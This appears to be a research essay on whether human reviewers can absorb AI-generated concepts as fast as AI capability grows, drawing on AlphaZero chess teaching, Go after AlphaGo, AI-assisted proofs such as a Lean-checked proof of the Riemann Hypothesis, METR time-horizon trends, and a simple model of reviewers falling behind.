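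The study's design leaves other explanations open. The researchers randomly assigned different puzzles for the tests before and after teaching, but four puzzles per concept are too few to even out differences in difficulty. No control group of grandmasters studied ordinary AlphaZero positions for an hour, although the researchers had included that comparison for the student network. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that top players look for unobvious ideas anyway. The researchers also didn't test the players again weeks later, so the study doesn't show whether they remembered what they had learned.

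### What the players did and didn't pick up

The best-documented success involves the concept that includes the queen sacrifice prepared by provoking a pawn to h6. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later offers a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster explained afterwards that the queen move stopped an enemy knight from advancing and protected a pawn, and called the later pawn advance "not natural". Explaining what a move is for is close to what a reviewer would have to do. But even the researchers found it hard to say what the two puzzles had in common, so the grandmaster may have understood each plan without learning one general concept.

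In some cases players named AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, which Schut and colleagues attribute to overthinking. These players had thought of the idea but couldn't tell that it worked in that position, or didn't trust it. This would make little practical difference to a reviewer, since a good plan is lost whether the reviewer rejects it or never understands it.

A grandmaster may also have sensible reasons to reject a superhuman program's move. AlphaZero was trained to play the objectively best move, but human players also consider their opponent's weaknesses and their own remaining time and energy. A plan that requires ten precise follow-up moves may therefore be wrong for a person even if it is right for AlphaZero.

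These results can be roughly compared with learning rates measured in schools. A rise from 25% to 47% is about 0.98 log-odds. Each player had tried and then studied four puzzles per concept, so the gain was about 0.25 per puzzle, against 0.09 per practice opportunity in the median school dataset. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.45, even if every puzzle is treated as independent evidence. At 0.25, the players would have needed about six more puzzles per concept to reach 80%. Each puzzle took them 11 to 15 minutes, including time to study the answer, which is close to the faster of the two assumptions in the estimate of concepts per year. The results therefore give no sign that machine-made concepts are much slower to learn than school material, at least for the best players in the world and for concepts chosen because another network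 could learn them.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 position paper, describes the concepts as "alien, but learnable" and argues that people need new words for the ideas machines use. "Learnable" fits some of the concepts, but the grandmasters' scores did not rise on five of the 13. New words might well have helped, since they had no name for any of the ideas they were learning.

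### Teaching the reason as well as the move

If examples alone teach slowly, explanations might help people learn faster, but someone first has to produce explanations worth learning. Press and Golubev (2026) found in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that language models do this badly. They took 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish, the strongest chess program, preferred one move and a second move lost the advantage. They showed a language model four positions that could arise after the good move and four that could arise after the weaker one, and asked it to name a pattern that distinguished the two groups. They then tested the pattern on 24 new positions, including eight in which the good move had been played but the advantage was later lost. They included these eight to catch patterns that fitted the examples by accident. One such pattern was that Black had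 a pawn on d6.

Each pattern's score was its lowest accuracy on any group of new positions. When Press and Golubev asked eight leading models for explanations directly, the models averaged between 3% and 17%. They got higher scores by first having each model build a library of patterns that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones, then choosing from it. With this method, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the best result in the study.

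Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the library version in about 60% of 232 choices. The margin of error just includes an even split, and nobody tested whether the players learned anything from the explanations. Many of the patterns were already familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. The method may help a student understand a strong program's moves in human terms, but these results are weak evidence that language models can put the program's unfamiliar ideas into words.

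People have sometimes picked ideas out of AI games by hand. Press and Golubev mention AlphaZero's habit of pushing the pawn in front of a rook all the way to h6 to confine a castled king, which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan identified from its games in their 2019 book *Game Changer*. The idea is easy to state and recognise, unlike the manoeuvre behind Qc1, and such ideas probably reach human players first.

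### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a better test of a whole profession because programs overtook its players suddenly. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. The best professionals were stronger than any program until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and professionals soon began to train with similar programs.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It uses a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. Because the same program evaluates every game, players from different decades can be compared, which ordinary ratings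 don't allow.

The quality of professional Go players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to improve after 2016–17, though Scientific American said the improvement may not be enough for people to beat the programs consistently. Professionals also began to play previously unseen moves more often and earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues found that such moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but were associated with better decisions afterwards. They say only that the programs may have prompted players to explore, because a study of this kind can't rule out other causes. However, the timing of the improvement, after such a long plateau, makes another explanation unlikely.

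Higher scores don't necessarily mean that players understood more. The scores come from the same kind of program that professionals now study, so a player who memorises the moves it rates highest will score well even without knowing the reasons for them. Memorising is easiest in the opening, because every game starts from the same empty board. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a later study of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that professionals made better decisions when they followed strategies suggested by a program. The improvement was largest early in the game, where memorised moves help most.

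Memory can't account for everything, since after enough moves almost every game reaches a position nobody has seen before. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from later in the game, using professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers measured how much the fate of each part of the board depended on the others. For each position, they had the program KataGo predict who would end up controlling each point, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas shifted together. These links form a network, and its largest eigenvalue, which they call tension, summarises how strongly the whole board is connected. When tension is high, one move can affect several unresolved fights at once.

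Tension peaks in the middle of the game, and it was consistently higher for professionals after 2016 than before. Players seem to have learned to leave more fights unresolved, as the programs do. But they play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than earlier professionals did, whereas the programs that Cerioli and colleagues collected from computer tournaments do the opposite. Professionals therefore didn't simply copy where the programs place their stones, and they appear to have learned something more general than a list of moves.

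Random moves, however, produce even more tension, because they leave weak stones all over the board, so the measure reflects the kind of position players choose more than how well they play it. Professionals have adopted the programs' more complicated style without gaining their ability to manage it. Cerioli and colleagues, who measured errors separately, found that in balanced positions, human mistakes become steadily more frequent until late in the middle game, while the tournament programs seem to keep their error rates low throughout.

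AlphaGo alone does not fully explain the timing. Tension began to rise after 2008, when earlier and much weaker programs were improving. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues note that earlier research found the same pattern in professional openings, which changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then stabilised. Professionals therefore took up much of the new style within about three years, but several more years of access to the programs did not produce a similar rise.

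### Human and engine ratings in chess

Chess players have been able to learn from superhuman programs for longer than Go players have. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and within about a decade programs on ordinary computers were stronger than any person. Kasparov's rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, peaked at 2,851 in 1999. The highest rating since then is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014, only 31 points more.

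Chess programs improved much faster than the best human players. The top program rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose almost 600 points, from about 2,900 at the end of 2006 to nearly 3,500 at the end of 2018. The top human rating rose 22 points, from 2,813 in October 2006 to 2,835 in December 2018.

Elo ratings can't show that people learned almost nothing from the programs, because a rating only compares a player with others in the same pool. If all grandmasters improve equally by learning from computers, their ratings need not change. A world champion today might find stronger moves than Kasparov did in 1999 and still have about the same rating, because today's opponents find stronger moves too. Shin and colleagues avoided this problem in Go by using one program to judge every move.

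The human and computer lists are also separate pools. Programs earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs, so ratings of 3,500 on the computer list and 2,835 on the human list don't reliably predict the result of a match between the two. The trend within each list is more informative than the gap between them, but part of the programs' gain came from faster computers, so their trend mixes new knowledge with extra calculation that no person could learn.

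The ratings do show that access to much stronger programs did not let the best human players keep up with them. Part of the reason is that a chess program gives players plenty of practice but little explanation. They still have to work out why a recommended move is good, and the answer may be a long calculation with no general lesson. In Go, where the record is clearer, professionals had every incentive to learn and improved for the first time in decades, but they remained much weaker than the programs.

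## How fast mathematicians have absorbed AI-made proofs in 2026

A mathematical proof, unlike a chess program's move, has to include every step that justifies its conclusion, but people may still not understand it. During 2026, AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. The dates when people announced, checked and explained these proofs show roughly how long experts take to understand a proof they already know is correct.

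| Result | Announced | Checked | Readable account | Still not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | 20 May | – | Companion paper by nine mathematicians | – |
| Two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros | August | Around the same time, by two mathematicians and by computer | Paper in August, new proof in September | Little |
| OpenAI's October release | 6 October | 300 of 719 results in computer-checkable form by mid-October | AI-written manuscripts | Unclear for most |
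| Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | 21 November, by computer | Partial accounts from 21 November | Why the central inequality holds |

A dash marks an entry with no firm date or assessment.

### Results that people could work with at once

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. One of OpenAI's language models disproved the conjecture, the company announced on 20 May, and nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the result as the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. Disproving the conjecture requires arrangements of points with more unit distances than Erdős thought possible, so people at least had a definite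 object to study.

The August result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for slightly more than 5/12 of the nontrivial zeros. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to raise the proportion to slightly more than 2/3. Anthropic describes the result as a by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself. Claude wrote a paper on its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them, which Alpöge and Furman did.

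Two employees of the company that built the model are not independent referees, so what other mathematicians did next is better evidence that people understood the result. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård from October. In November, Ye (2026) gave another proof, based on older papers, in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, and asked whether someone could have combined those papers' methods 26 years before Claude. If so, people lacked only a link between ideas they already had, which may be why they needed just weeks to absorb the result.

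### Hundreds of manuscripts in one day

OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, and sources count them differently. The Indian Express reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Quanta Magazine reports 377 results, probably by counting in a similar way to the families, though the difference of five is unexplained. Understanding AI reports 706, which is closer to the number of manuscripts and may reflect a different cut-off.

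OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, leaving 719, after a sign error in one invalidated an argument and a construction used in the other two. By the company's count, 300 of the 719 main results, or 42%, existed in a form that a computer can check. That count may overstate how many had passed a strict test. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet run the most demanding checks on many of the results (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). There seems to be no count of how many results people have read closely enough to explain.

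If a specialist needed a month to absorb each family, the whole release would take 31 years of specialist time. The month is an assumption, but even at a week each, the total would be about seven years. The problem is mainly a backlog that more readers could reduce, since many of the individual results may be no harder than ordinary research papers.

A readable manuscript can also explain a different proof from the one a computer checked. OpenAI published both a written proof and a computer-checkable proof of its announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Torres describes a preprint in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the two proofs do not correspond. If they are right, the computer's approval of the second proof gives readers no assurance about the written one. Reviewers would face the same danger if an AI system gave them a sound plan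 with an explanation that did not describe why the plan worked.

### What Lean confirmed about the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann Hypothesis, along with a generalised version for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published a short note but no paper. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of code, or 17,374,215 lines according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

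A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote it. The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written several independent versions. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

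In the post of 12 November, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Computers can deal with the last three, but someone has to read the formal statement. For the Riemann Hypothesis that was easy, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already put a statement of it into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In ordinary notation it amounts to one line:

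if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

Here ζ is the zeta function, s is a complex number and Re(s) is its real part. A number theorist can confirm in a minute that this statement is Riemann's claim. It is the only part of the 17 million lines that a person has to understand to trust the result.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement on 21 November, one day after the announcement. According to Torres, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the one in Mathlib, and Lean's kernel and several other checkers had accepted the proof. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the statement expressed "full confidence" in the proof of the classical hypothesis, though some of the slowest checks were still running the next day.

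Others also checked the generalised version themselves. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the proof through two independent checkers, and one accepted it in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three.

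### Why the code doesn't explain the proof

A proof can be valid without showing the reader why the theorem is true. For example, Lean has a command called omega that proves basic facts about whole numbers automatically. That one word is enough to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A person would explain that the numbers are 2a and 2b, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. None of this reasoning appears in the one-word proof.

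Alpöge's code has the opposite fault of spelling out far too much. Maier reports that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments to show which ones matter. Alpöge noticed the same problem when he had Claude turn the argument into prose. The first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. A text that gives such remarks the same weight as the decisive idea is hard to learn from, even if every sentence is correct.

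The code also left out where some of the ideas came from. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb says that key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić. This became clear only when people interpreted the proof. A specialist who knew those results could have used them as a starting point.

The number of lines in a formal proof is a poor guide to how much a person would have to learn. In September Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, although mathematicians had understood a proof since the 1990s. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026), and it can be very large. Alpöge has also acknowledged that his code contains many unnecessary developments.

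Early reports gave an even more misleading figure for the proof's length. In a footnote to his announcement, Alpöge wrote that he had amused himself by producing a written version and "hit 250,000+ pages". Many people took this as the length of the proof, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said the number surprised him more than the claim itself. On 23 November Alpöge apologised and said he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Some outlets were still repeating the number in December.

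Alpöge himself did not understand the whole argument when he published it. He had steered the work from 6 October to 16 November and found the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also said he had little mastery of automorphic forms on higher rank groups, one of the main subjects in the proof. This is unusual for the author of a major proof, and it meant that other mathematicians could not simply ask him to explain the hard parts.

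### From code to a readable account

People soon had a rough picture of the argument. It adapts a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann Hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Stepanov built polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points, a property called multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, so Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, the chain has about √X links, so a sum up to one million needs about a thousand.

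Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has outlined the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of its main ideas, a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. For example, the only whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,000 is zero. Many mathematicians could follow the idea at this level within days, but that would not let them reconstruct the proof.

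Rubinstein wrote his fuller account with three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini, and posted a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. It deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from an inequality he calls (M), which sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers. He does not prove (M) but, in the longer version, reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language. He proves none of these outright and works through only the simplest case in full. The Lean code proves (M), but the draft does not yet explain to a human reader why (M) is true.

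On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two shorter versions of the Lean proof. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Its theorem statements are identical to the original's, and by the next day it had passed Rubinstein's checks with six kernels. The other version, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, four times as many, which suggests that shortening a proof and making it clear are different tasks.

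A six-page account of the argument, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), appeared a week later. It considers a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. If the average of these samples stays below a certain limit, the Riemann Hypothesis must be true, because a zero off the line would eventually push the average past that limit. The note proves this implication but not that the average stays below the limit. Readers still have to rely on the Lean proof for that bound, as MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) points out. The bound has much the same role as Rubinstein's (M). Both accounts explain why the hypothesis follows from an inequality, but rely on the computer for the proof of that inequality.

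Slijepčević's team in Zagreb tried to write a complete account of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. He says at least ten accounts of the basic ideas, including one by his team, appeared within 24 hours of the announcement, but they covered only the top 15 to 20% of the proof. The rest depended on the exact construction of the chain of theta lifts. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, and mathematicians prompted them several hundred times to keep them from getting lost. The team says the result is the first such account.

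By early December there were several such texts, and Root.cz mentions two of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent mathematician had fully reviewed those two. Slijepčević thinks a professional mathematician could now check the whole argument by hand, but it would probably take several years. AI agents produced a readable text in days, and a person may need several hundred times as long to read it properly. That reading time is what matters when a reviewer has to understand a plan before approving it.

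### A normal delay or a growing backlog

Mathematicians need time to absorb difficult proofs. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three papers in 2002 and 2003, but other mathematicians did not publish full accounts of it until 2006, even though his papers totaled fewer than 100 pages and he could answer questions about them. By that standard, two weeks is far too early to conclude that people can't understand the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

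The people closest to the proof mostly expect a delay before it is well understood. Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, and the Lean code shrank within five days. Slijepčević believes a shorter, more elegant proof exists, perhaps one that borrows an idea from the original. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, also expects understanding to take time, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

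A delay of a few years becomes a serious problem if proofs like this come every month rather than once a decade. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared how "digested" three AI-assisted results were that had been announced on the same day in November. The least digested was the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The others were a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids and a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In an October lecture, he had warned that a blind focus on solving problems was "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". According to The Indian Express, he argues that people learn from failed attempts and partial progress, and that AI can reach the answer before they have had the chance.

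Checking by people was already slow compared with what AI systems could do. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which was written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had spent months reading the draft. Readers using AI models took about eight hours to send Vakil reports of problems in it. Even if some of those reports are mistaken, few experts would want to spend months on a draft before checking it with AI.

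New work also began to build on the Riemann proof before anyone had fully understood it. On 29 November, nine days after the announcement, the organisation Axiom Math claimed to have extended the method to a wider class of zeta functions. The extension assumes three outside results as axioms, and at the start of December nobody had confirmed that they were stated correctly. If mathematicians can build on a theorem they have checked but not understood, they are under less pressure to understand it first.

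So far, the evidence better fits a delay in understanding individual results than a permanent loss of understanding. Mathematicians absorbed the August result in only weeks and are making progress on understanding the Riemann proof. But the October release alone contained more than 365 families of results, and AI systems are still getting faster at producing them. Unless AI also makes proofs much quicker to learn, not just to write up, the backlog of undigested results will probably grow.

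### Why other plans are harder to review

Mathematicians can wait to understand a proof that Lean has checked because they already know the result is correct. Most plans have no such checker, so a reviewer who doesn't understand one can't verify it that way. A proposal for a new drug or factory depends on facts about the world that may turn out to be wrong, and people may not agree on what would count as success, let alone be able to state it in one line as they can for the Riemann Hypothesis.

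Sernau and colleagues could also safely remove more than 99% of the proof's code because Lean could verify that the rest still proved the same theorems. By contrast, someone who simplifies a factory plan to make it easier to follow changes the plan, and may not find out until the factory opens that they removed an essential detail.

Delay also matters more outside mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis will still be true in ten years, but a plan to contain an epidemic could be useless within a month. Most plans also won't attract as much attention as this proof, which teams in several countries competed to explain, with a famous prize at stake. Most plans should be far easier to understand than the Riemann proof, but their reviewers will have much less help and time.

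## Comparing human learning rates with AI capability growth

Reviewers without a proof checker will have to learn new concepts about as fast as AI systems start to rely on them. One reviewer could learn an estimated 140 concepts a year if each exercise takes an hour. Nobody has published a figure for how many new concepts AI systems start to rely on each year, so any comparison has to start from measures of capability growth.

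### The length of task an AI can complete

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

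p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster. GPT-5's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third and is inconsistent on the rest.

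METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. A dashboard by Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results file, gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's enlarged set of tasks, gives about three and a half months for recent models. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to three and a half raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

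The best models have become too capable for METR's earlier tasks. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the same model's horizon is about four hours at an 80% success rate. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

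The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction without changing how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

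A more serious weakness is that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most work depends on context and has no automatic score. METR compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

### Whether progress is speeding up

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and each model a capability C, so that the model's expected score is close to 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). The best models have gained about 14 points a year on this scale since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно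 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% higher, and the two figures cover different periods.

The main evidence for a sharper acceleration is a METR study of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the estimate from Anthropic's own index as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it calls that number very uncertain. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would shrink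 to about two.

Outsiders can't check this result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. TheZvi thinks the acceleration is real, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support the view that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

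The acceleration may also be confined to a few fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, for which the data were limited. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. This matters for reviewers because the fastest growth rates come from such tasks, while the plans they most need to understand have results that are hard to score.

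Forecasts don't settle whether human learning can keep pace with AI. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

### Progress on real work

AI companies have begun to publish their agents' success rates on the companies' own work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that its agents attempted between March and October. The estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

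These figures allow a rough estimate of doubling times. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours and 10 minutes in October. It therefore doubles every five months, close to METR's own trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling in about 19 months. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to much shorter tasks than the data cover. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

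Naam reaches similar 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would mean only that AI's horizon on real work lags its benchmark horizon by five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the gap is growing, as he argues, AI is improving more slowly at real work than at benchmarks.

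It is unclear which success rate matters for review. An AI system that fails half the time is an unreliable worker, but it may still produce the best available plan if critics can pick out its successes, as they would in Drexler's open agency model. The need for new concepts could then follow the faster trend.

### Short-lived tests and long training

How long a hard benchmark lasts is a cruder measure of the pace. In late 2023 researchers published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by specialists. Experts with doctorates scored about 65% in their own fields, and GPT-4 scored about 39%. OpenAI's o1 model overtook the experts within a year, and after about two years the best models scored above 90%. METR's tasks lasted about 14 months, from March 2025 until the warning of May 2026, even though METR enlarged the set in the meantime.

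Someone who started a science doctorate when GPQA appeared would finish in 2028 or 2029, at least four years after an AI system had overtaken the experts on the test. Reviewers who start training for one year's AI systems will therefore find several newer generations in use by the time they qualify.

The contrast overstates people's disadvantage. A benchmark's lifetime depends on how hard its designers made it, and an experienced reviewer doesn't have to repeat years of training for each new model.

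### No measure counts concepts

Specialists wrote the questions in GPQA and know the answers. METR has also timed people completing most of its tasks. An AI system could therefore get top marks on both without using any concept that people lack. Most of the growth on these measures so far may come from AI systems learning what people already know. If so, it has added little or nothing to what reviewers must learn.

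Longer tasks don't necessarily need more concepts. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a long task must depend on one another. Its example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An agent may need patience and a good memory for this, but perhaps no concept that an experienced programmer would struggle to understand.

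The same progress can appear as a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months if the index rises 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4 points.

The number of concepts reviewers have to learn depends greatly on whether new concepts scale with index points or with task length. If the horizon starts at four hours and the index rises by 14 points a year, ten new concepts per point would mean 140 every year. Ten per extra hour of task length would mean about 240 in the first year, 1,700 in the second and 11,600 in the third. The capability data give no reason to prefer either assumption.

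Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a proper scale. On a thermometer, each degree is the same amount of extra heat. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a small gain in score might be a large gain in capability or hardly any. If so, questions such as whether AI progress is speeding up have no clear answer.

Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, even though time horizons are measured in ordinary hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some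 of the early doublings may have required very little improvement.

### A simple model of falling behind

A small model shows what follows if the number of new concepts does grow exponentially. Let N(t) be the number of new concepts that the best plans have come to need after t years, and H(t) the number a reviewer has learned by then:

N(t) = N₀(2^(t/T) − 1)

H(t) = u·t

Here T is the doubling time, N₀ is the number of new concepts that plans come to require during the first doubling time, and u is the number of concepts a reviewer learns in a year. Both totals start at zero, so the reviewer begins with no backlog and falls behind when N passes H. The example uses N₀ = 100, which is invented for illustration. A T of four months matches METR's recent trend, while a T of one year allows for concepts accumulating more slowly than capability grows.

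| Concepts learned a year | Falls behind if T is one year | Falls behind if T is four months |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | After 1.8 years | From the start |
| 860 (ten-minute exercises) | After 5.6 years | After 1.1 years |
| 1,400 (tenfold uptake) | After 6.5 years | After 1.5 years |
| 14,000 (hundredfold uptake) | After 10.5 years | After 2.9 years |

With a four-month doubling time, plans initially require N₀ × ln 2 / T, or 208, new concepts a year. The reviewer learns only 140 a year, so a backlog forms immediately.

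Once reviewers learn fast enough to stay ahead for a few years, making them ten times faster keeps them ahead for only about four more doubling times. The hundredfold reviewer in the table therefore stays ahead only four years longer than the tenfold reviewer when T is one year, and less than a year and a half longer when T is four months. Shortening T reduces the time reviewers stay ahead far more than slow learning does.

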